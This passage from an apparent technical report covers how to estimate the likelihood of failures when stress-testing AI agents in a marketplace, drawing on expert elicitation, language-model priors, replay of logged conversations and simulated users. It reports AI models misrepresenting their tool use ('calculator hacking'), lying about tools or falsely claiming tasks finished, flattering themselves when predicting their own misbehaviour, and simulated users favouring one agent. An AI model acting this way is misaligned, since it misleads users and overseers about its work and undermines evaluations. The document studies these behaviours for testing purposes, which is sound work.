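| Judged realism | Probably rejected | Needs other criteria | Accepted |
| Legal and supervisory norms | Foreseeable | Arguably foreseeable | Doubtful |
| Specification limits | Inside, if everyday language is covered | Outside, unless updates are covered | Inside |

The clumsy request is probable in real use but judged unrealistic, and the reverse is true of the motiveless message. Language models easily produce fluent text and readily approve it, so a search that relies only on realism scores will tend to report failures like the motiveless message and miss those that untidy users cause every day.

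The definitions also differ in how a search can use them. It can calculate the reward for a step from a probability, a Mahalanobis distance or a rank of surprise. History matching, realism scores, norms and specification limits work more naturally as filters that admit or exclude a disturbance before the search compares likelihoods. Only a probability lets the tester estimate how many failures to expect in a year.

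A tester can combine a filter with a ranking, but the order affects which inputs remain. If a realism filter came first, it would discard the clumsy request before anyone had checked how common it is. For requests and messages, it makes more sense to start with frequencies from the logs and use judges only for inputs the logs do not cover. The logs are of little use for updates, so there the tester has to rely on forecasts or on what the developer had a duty to foresee.

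## Eliciting a prior from experts and from language models

Elicitation turns what people know into a probability distribution, and a tester can use it to get forecasts of updates. It needs a procedure because experts tend not to think in distributions, as Williams, Wilson and Wilson point out in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

### From answers to a distribution

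Suppose a tester wants to know how many agents in the bicycle market a faulty update will reach before its provider withdraws it. The usual steps are as follows.

1. The tester chooses a quantity that somebody could count afterwards. An expert can picture a number of agents much more easily than a variance.
2. The tester asks for quantiles, which are values that the quantity stays below with a given probability. One common sequence starts with the minimum and maximum and then asks for the median and quartiles. This order helps to counter overconfidence and the habit of staying close to the first number mentioned.
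3. A program finds the curve that comes closest to the answers.
4. The tester shows the expert what the curve implies, and the expert can revise the answers. Williams and colleagues, who were planning a clinical trial, turned each doctor's medians into a picture of 100 patients coloured by test result.
5. If there are several experts, the tester combines their distributions.

The simplest way to combine forecasters' probabilities is to average them. If one forecaster gives the instalment update a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent, the average is 2.55 per cent. A logarithmic pool uses the geometric mean and rescales it, which gives 0.7 per cent. The choice matters most when one forecaster calls the update impossible. If the other still says 5 per cent, the ordinary average is 2.5 per cent, but the logarithmic pool gives zero, so a single forecaster can remove a disturbance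 from the support.

### Cooke's classical model and the Sheffield framework

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, to which the tester knows the answers and the experts do not. The weight of expert $i$ is

$$w_i \propto C_i \times I_i ,$$

where $C_i$ measures calibration and $I_i$ is larger for narrower distributions. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

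If an expert gives quartiles for ten questions, about a quarter of the true answers should fall into each of the four ranges. $C_i$ is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right. A split of 3, 2, 2 and 3 gives a $C_i$ of about 0.94. If an overconfident expert has five answers below the lower quartile and five above the upper one, $C_i$ is about 0.003. Narrow ranges raise $I_i$, but seldom by enough to offset the low $C_i$.

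The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion. A facilitator trains the experts in probability, asks about their evidence and any vested interests, and collects their individual judgements. The experts then compare their distributions and try to agree on one that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

Williams and colleagues tried SHELF and the classical model with three specialists in motor neurone disease and ten seed questions. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, SHELF scored 34.9, the classical model 36.3, equal weights 37.3 and the best single expert 40.2. The gaps between the pooling methods are small for ten questions, and the experts had answered every question alone before they discussed it under SHELF.

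The classical model gave one of the three experts no weight. That expert's answers differed sharply from the others' on four questions, all of which asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. Without those questions, that expert would have had the largest weight, 0.45.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the classical model beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But that comparison used the classical model's own measure of success, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reanalyzes the 45 studies, calculating the classical weights for each question from the other questions, and finds that a Bayesian pooling rule outscored the classical model more often than not. The case for asking several experts is therefore stronger than the case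 for any particular way of combining their answers.

### Questions for the marketplace

| Question | Can experts answer it? |
|---|---|
| How many of the next ten updates will make the buyer's agent refuse at least 1 in 100 requests that it now accepts? | Yes, and the tester can check by repeating the requests after each update |
| How many of the market's 1,000 busiest agents run on the same model? | Yes, because each operator knows its own |
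| How many agents will a faulty update reach? | For typical cases, but not for extreme ones |
| How likely is a seller's agent to send this exact sentence? | No, because there are too many possible sentences to compare |
| How likely is a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought of? | No, and the simulator could not run it anyway |

When several agents could fail from the same cause, the tester needs to ask the expert conditional questions. An expert asked for the correlation between 20 agents' failures will probably guess. The tester can instead ask how likely a faulty update is, and then how many of the 20 agents would overspend if it happened.

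Seed questions could come from published measurements. For example, a tester could ask experts how many of 189 endpoints showed a suspected model change in a little over four months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 29. The experts would have to answer without looking up the number.

### Why the tails are the weak point

Suppose an expert says that a faulty update will reach 100 agents in the median case and that there is a 5 per cent chance of more than 500. At least two standard curves fit these answers exactly. One is the lognormal distribution. Another is the log-Student-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of agents follows a Student's t distribution, here with 3 degrees of freedom. Student's t has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The number of agents at quantile $q$ is

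$$100\,e^{0.978\,z_q} \;\text{ (lognormal)}, \qquad 100\,e^{0.684\,t_q} \;\text{ (log-Student-t)},$$

where $z_q$ and $t_q$ are the corresponding quantiles of the standard normal and Student's t distributions.

| Quantile | Lognormal | Log-Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| 75th percentile | 193 | 169 |
| 95th percentile | 500 | 500 |
| 99th percentile | 970 | 2,200 |
| 99.9th percentile | 2,100 | 108,000 |

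The chance that a faulty update reaches more than 10,000 agents is about 1 in 800,000 on the first curve and 1 in 300 on the second. In adaptive stress testing, this event would contribute −13.6 to the reward under the first curve and −5.7 under the second, although the expert's answers were the same for both.

The tester could show the expert both 99.9th percentiles and ask which looks right, but the expert has no experience to judge by. Only about one faulty update in 1,000 would exceed the 99.9th percentile, and if one major update a year is faulty, as in the year that OpenAI described, 1,000 faulty updates would take 1,000 years. Seed questions do not help much either. If an expert's "99.9th percentile" is only a 99th percentile, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of ten true answers exceeds it.

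A known limit on the number of agents narrows the gap between the two curves. If the market has only 3,000 agents, the chance that an update reaches all of them is 0.025 per cent on the first curve and 0.8 per cent on the second, which is still about 30 times as high.

Forecasts of AI progress have already failed in this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. On benchmarks such as MATH, the actual scores were in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

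### Recent panels on AI risk

No published panel has estimated how agents in a marketplace behave, but several have estimated other risks from AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 experts to a pilot study of how much a language model would help criminals create malware. Seven answered every question, and the team excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood the question. Against a baseline success rate of 25 per cent, the experts estimated 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent with models that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks, though their opinions diverged widely.

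In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe a later, larger study of ransomware. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The number of agents that an update reaches is also a quantity rather than a probability.

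Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A tester therefore can't assume that narrow ranges from two experts mean the same thing.

Much larger panels do not remove this disagreement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and change their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it would shrink with more experts even if they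 disagreed just as much. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date, so a tester asking about an agent market has to define the failure event just as precisely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed another large panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* and found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, which a tester would miss by collecting only best guesses.

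Few of these estimates have been checked against events. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3 per cent a year for the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gain certain abilities. At 0.3 per cent a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 333 years, which makes the estimate hard to check.

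Researchers can check forecasts of nearer and more common events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions, so it makes sense to include both groups in a panel on agent markets.

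### Language models as sources of priors

A tester can also ask a language model for a prior. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) prompts the model to propose several distributions, justify them and state its confidence in each. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) builds the distribution from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so the model does not have to describe the distribution in words.

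A third approach is to simulate a panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give one language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona makes an estimate and explains it. Another copy of the model then summarises the arguments, and the personas revise their estimates.

To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked for single-round estimates of how well particular AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for a guess based on the average of the other results. But the ranges the personas called plausible contained the actual result in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates lost most or all of their value.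 A model may therefore help little with a seller's agent it has never read about.

Language models can come close to human panels on probabilities. On the malware questions from Murray and colleagues, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5.0. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The simulated experts also varied less than the human experts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that models gave useful estimates of population statistics on familiar topics but performed poorly on specialised health data.

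Adding personas does little to vary the estimates. In the first round, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 between models with the same persona. After the discussion, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4. Agreement between personas at the end of such a panel is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right.

If $N$ forecasters have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging

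$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents that used the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.2.

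Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said about 50 per cent, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors because neither knew the answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that measured agreement depends on what one counts as independence and which questions one includes.

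### Asking a model about agents like itself

A model that supplies a prior for a market full of language-model agents has to predict behaviour like its own, and it may overlook the same things as the agents. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behaviour. The study measured how often models misused tools, lied under pressure or gave in to a user's mistaken objection, among other things, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. It covered nine evaluations and models from six companies.

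| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

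The models' answers described AI assistants in general, and fitted other models almost as well as the models that gave them. The answers were also flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models that had only a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the study could not rule out a small improvement.

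This kind of bias would distort a search. Suppose sellers' agents mislead buyers about fees in 20 per cent of messages, but a model estimates 5 per cent. If the messages are independent, a path with three misleading messages looks 64 times less likely than it is, and the search may report a different failure instead.

Asking about agents in general removes much of the flattery, but a correlation of 0.28 is still weak. Measurements of other models are a better guide overall, but they fail in some settings. In an evaluation of whether agents break policies they must follow, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with that of the model under test. A buyer's agent with a spending limit faces a similar constraint, so the tester should run the relevant agents where possible instead of asking any model what they would do.

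### Critical states named by people

Experts who cannot give probabilities may still recognise a dangerous situation. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used such judgements to steer adaptive stress testing of a simulated driverless car on a three-lane motorway. At each step, the search chose one of five actions for each of the eight nearest vehicles, giving 390,625 possible combinations. No probability distribution over these combinations was available.

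People labelled moments from earlier simulations as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. At each step before the end of a run, the search received the reward

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\,\mu + \sigma^2\,h(s) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the network's average prediction that state $s$ is dangerous, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its predictions, and $\beta$ is a weight. When the predictions vary more, the reward depends more on $h(s)$, a simple score based on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of the two starting situations, the median share of time steps with a violation of formal safety rules rose from 21 per cent with the simple score alone to 32 per cent with the labels.

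The search therefore found failures with more dangerous driving, as Du and Driggs-Campbell intended. But $\mu$ estimates whether a person would call a situation dangerous if it arose, while the disturbance model must estimate how often it arises. A lorry swerving across three lanes is very rare but almost always dangerous, so the swerve would lower the total under the original reward but can raise it under this one.

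In the bicycle market, an expert might name "the price has changed since the agreement" as a critical state. A tester can use this to decide which negotiations to explore first and still rank the failures by $\log p(x \mid s)$, though $p$ has to come from another source. If the expert has named the wrong states, the search may waste time or miss a failure, but the likelihood of each failure it finds stays the same.

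## Learning a prior from records of use and from simulated users

Companies that run agents hold records of what users ask and how the agents reply. A tester can build a disturbance model by counting events in these records, but the recorded replies go out of date when an agent's model changes. The messages the agent received may still be useful, because people will probably want similar things from the new model.

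### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues; OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to test an unreleased model on recent ChatGPT conversations. The method picks user messages at random and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a second model checks that reply for 20 categories of bad behaviour. Because the conversations are real, they contain few signs that the model is being tested.

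For a new model $X$ and openings from the conversations of an older model $Y$, the forecast rate of category $c$ is

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\,P_X(c \mid h) .$$

Here $h$ is an opening, $D_Y(h)$ is its share of the old traffic, and $P_X(c \mid h)$ is the probability that the new model's reply to $h$ falls into category $c$.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, users who had not agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files. The categories range from sexual content to lying about a tool's results.

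The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the figures they compared the forecasts with. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

Over the 60 forecasts for these three models, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

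Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses a fixed set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts for 7 (54 per cent).

The second alternative forecasts that each category's rate will be the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A tester does not know beforehand which rates will change, so it is hard to use the method only where it helps.

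The correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the measured rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The measured rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. In adaptive stress testing, an error of that size would lower a path's log-likelihood by 3.0 each time the behaviour occurred.

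### Stale openings and unfaithful environments

A forecast can be wrong because users have begun to write different things, or because the simulation does not run the model as the real service does. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it replay its own conversations. The error in the original forecast is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)} ,$$

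where $r_c(5.4)$ is the rate in real use. The first factor compares old openings with current ones in the same simulation, so it measures how stale the old openings are. The second compares the simulation with real use on current openings, so it measures how faithful the environment is.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live service. They have since fixed the mismatch.

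The two factors can also cancel. If stale openings double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right, but the next forecast will be wrong if only one of the two errors persists. A tester should measure both factors even when the forecast was good.

Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts during those weeks may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues had taken openings from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent weeks might have worked better.

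### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers rarely have access to private logs, but they can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time.

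In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. On WildChat data, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the models in the original conversations did not have this fault.

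The forecasts were much worse for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll compared the forecasts with ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agent tasks than OpenAI's coding service. A market where agents negotiate and pay differs even more from WildChat, so public chat data would probably be a poor guide for testing one.

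### Simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The new model may make a call that the old one never made, and a real tool could then delete a file or send a message. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They tested this by forecasting the behaviour of GPT-5.5 from about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4.

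The model that played the tools had four aids:

- the record of the original session, including any faults that had occurred
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their replies
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases when the tool model had no aids, and in 49.5 per cent when the tool model had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

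This is good evidence that the simulation works for ordinary sessions, but weaker evidence that it would work in a search for failures. Such a search is designed to find unusual paths, and the record of the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path. The judge and the tool model were also both built on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have missed mistakes typical of that model.

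In the bicycle market, a tester could simulate the search and payment software in the same way, using a copy of the listings from the day in question. The sessions would also supply realistic tool faults at the rate they occurred, which bug reports cannot do.

### What logs leave out

A sample of n logged conversations gives little information about events rarer than about one in n. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages.

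New kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common before anyone recognises them. Williams and colleagues looked for them in about 700,000 conversations after the release of GPT-5.4 and found none. They calculate that, if their procedure catches every kind that appears at least ten times, they would probably have found any that made up at least one in 35,000 replies. In hindsight, the same procedure would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

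Rarity is also a problem when a tester uses the logged openings directly as a prior. If 1.3 million openings are all different, each has a probability of one in 1.3 million and contributes −14.1 to the reward. The reward is then no higher for a common kind of request than for a strange one, and every opening outside the sample has a probability of zero. The tester therefore has to count openings by category, as with any other text.

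A larger sample would not help with new features. If an update lets agents pay in instalments, users will start to ask about instalments. None of the old openings contains such a request, so the forecast for the new model would cover only the old kinds of purchase.

A company also can't use its logs to rerun other companies' agents. OpenAI can replay its conversations because it has the new model, but a market operator has only the messages that sellers' agents sent.

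The last gap is that logs don't contain replies to messages that were never sent. Suppose the old buyer's agent offered $180 and the seller's agent accepted. If the new buyer's agent offers $150, the log has no reply to that offer. Deployment simulation avoids the problem by stopping after one reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were estimating the rates of faults visible in a single reply, whereas overspending in a negotiation usually takes several messages.

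### Extrapolating to rarer events

A statistical method can partly fill the first of these gaps. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that has produced only harmless replies may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

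Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k} ,$$

and they estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. This form comes from extreme value theory. It implies that $-\log Q$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.001. The negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Two more steps of this size give 3.9, so one query in 100,000 should reach about 0.02.

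Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that a language model wrote to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability that none of the test queries had reached. The average error was a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 to 11,000 when they instead fitted a lognormal curve to all the scores.

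That gap shows that the estimate depends heavily on the shape assumed for the tail, as it did with the two curves that fitted one expert's answers. Here a larger sample showed which shape was better. But the largest deployments in these experiments were only a thousand times the size of the test set, and nobody has checked the method against the billions of queries that a popular service receives.

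The method also requires test queries and later queries to come from the same distribution. A tester could use 1,000 logged messages from sellers' agents to forecast the most harmful of the next 100,000 if sellers keep writing as they do now. The forecast would not cover messages on a new topic, such as instalments, or from a seller who has learned how the buyer's agent reacts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model.

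Small risks can also add up across queries when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent.

### Users who can react

Developers of driverless cars have also faced the problem of missing replies. If a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other cars keep to their recorded paths even when the car under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, and one may hit it from behind. Engineers therefore train traffic models on the recordings to predict each road user's next movement from the current situation, so that the simulated traffic can react. Many such models also give a probability for each possible movement, which adaptive stress testing can use as $p(x \mid s)$.

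Learned traffic models are least reliable in situations that rarely appear in the recordings. Each predicted movement becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small errors can add up and lead the simulation into such situations. A search for failures can also lead the simulation into them.

For conversations, the counterpart is a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. It can respond to an offer that appears in no log, such as $150. Two studies in 2026 compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. Both found that the choice of user changes the result.

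In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. A tester who used that simulator would record a failure rate of 22.2 per cent instead of the 36.4 per cent found with people.

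People were less polite than the simulators, wrote less and held back more information. The differences were large for GPT-4o, a common choice as a simulator:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Messages that change the approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

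Differences like these would distort a search that took its likelihoods from the simulator. A short message, such as the clumsy request for a bicycle "max 200 or 250 w helmet", would look 29 times less likely than it is. If messages were independent, a path with three such messages would look about 24,000 times less likely than it is, and the search would probably discard it.

A tester who has some human conversations could correct the log-likelihoods by adding the natural logarithm of 29, or about 3.4, for each short message. This correction changes how often short messages occur but not their content, and it works only for features that someone has measured.

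Making the simulator itself more realistic is harder. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator based on GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its features moved closer to those of people, but its overall similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably better simulators either. Four models that their developers had trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour led to lower success rates than people did, apparently because the models followed the task instructions badly.

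The study also casts doubt on the benchmark's definition of failure. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6 per cent of the official failures to be successes, and 33 per cent of the official successes to be failures or only partly successful. A better prior over users would not correct this, because the error is in how the tester defined failure.

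Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first compared simulators by using four different models to simulate the customer in 115 shopping tasks, with the same agent throughout. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator can therefore make the agent appear to improve by up to 9 percentage points.

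They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50 per cent. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2 per cent. The two averages were close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

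Part of the first difference may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails all five about one time in three. The measured success rate on such tasks would have risen on a second try even with the same simulator. Chance does not explain the second difference, because it should raise the measured rate for as many tasks in the middle of the range as it lowers.

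The agent's success rate also varied between groups of people. In the United States, it was 50.6 per cent with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A single simulated user can't represent this variety, so a prior over users needs a model of each group and the group's share of the market.

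For a search that reports kinds of failure, the causes matter even more than the rates. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The user alone caused 40.0 per cent of the failures with simulated users and 62.2 per cent of those with people. The agent alone caused 48.9 and 24.5 per cent, respectively. A tester who relied on simulated users would focus too much on the agent's own mistakes and too little on how it handles misunderstandings.

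### Checks that miss favouritism

Developers have begun to test user simulators before relying on them, but the tests have gaps. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten deliberate faults and examined whether existing checks scored the faulty users lower. The faults included pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early, approving broken work and favouring one agent. The tasks came from real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as games, websites and designs.

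Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed favouritism, even though it changed the scores and ranks of the agents under test. The checks' combined scores were also higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for normal ones. Such users sound natural and stay on topic, and the checks mostly measured qualities like these.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues developed a set of checks that detected all ten faults. To detect favouritism, they rank the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seem and compare this ranking with one from real users. They also tested how well this comparison separates groups of normal simulated users from groups that contain biased ones. The table shows the probability that a normal group scores higher than a biased one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The table also includes the behavioural part of the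 index that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used to compare simulators with people.

| Share of conversations with a biased user | Comparison of rankings | Earlier index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The new check works well when every simulated user is biased, but barely works when only one in ten is. It also needs a trustworthy ranking of agents from real users. In their comparison of six simulators, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues based such a ranking on about 1,000 real sessions for each of nine agents. Even the simulator that ranked the agents most accurately put about six of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. No simulator was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching the behaviour of users as a group and matching the behaviour of individual users.

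In the bicycle market, a biased simulated user could hide a failure completely. Suppose the tester counts an overspend only when the simulated user complains about the price. If that user never complains about one company's agent, the agent would look safe however much it paid. Checking the payment records would prevent this, but the simulated user could still favour the agent by giving it clearer instructions.

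### Simulated populations of agents

A simulated market needs many users and agents that respond to one another, and evidence from single simulated users suggests that it could go wrong in several ways. For example, small errors in behaviour multiply over a sequence of messages. If simulated buyers object to each late fee slightly less often than real buyers do, they will let a whole series of late fees pass much more often than real buyers would.

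Running every simulated agent on the same language model can also give their failures a common cause that the real market doesn't have. If a tester runs 20 sellers' agents on one model, and a certain phrase makes that model cut its price, all 20 will cut their prices together. The search would then report a collapse of the whole market as one fairly likely event. That collapse would be a real risk if all 20 real sellers used the model, but if only three did, only those three would cut their prices. The tester therefore needs to know each model's share of the market.

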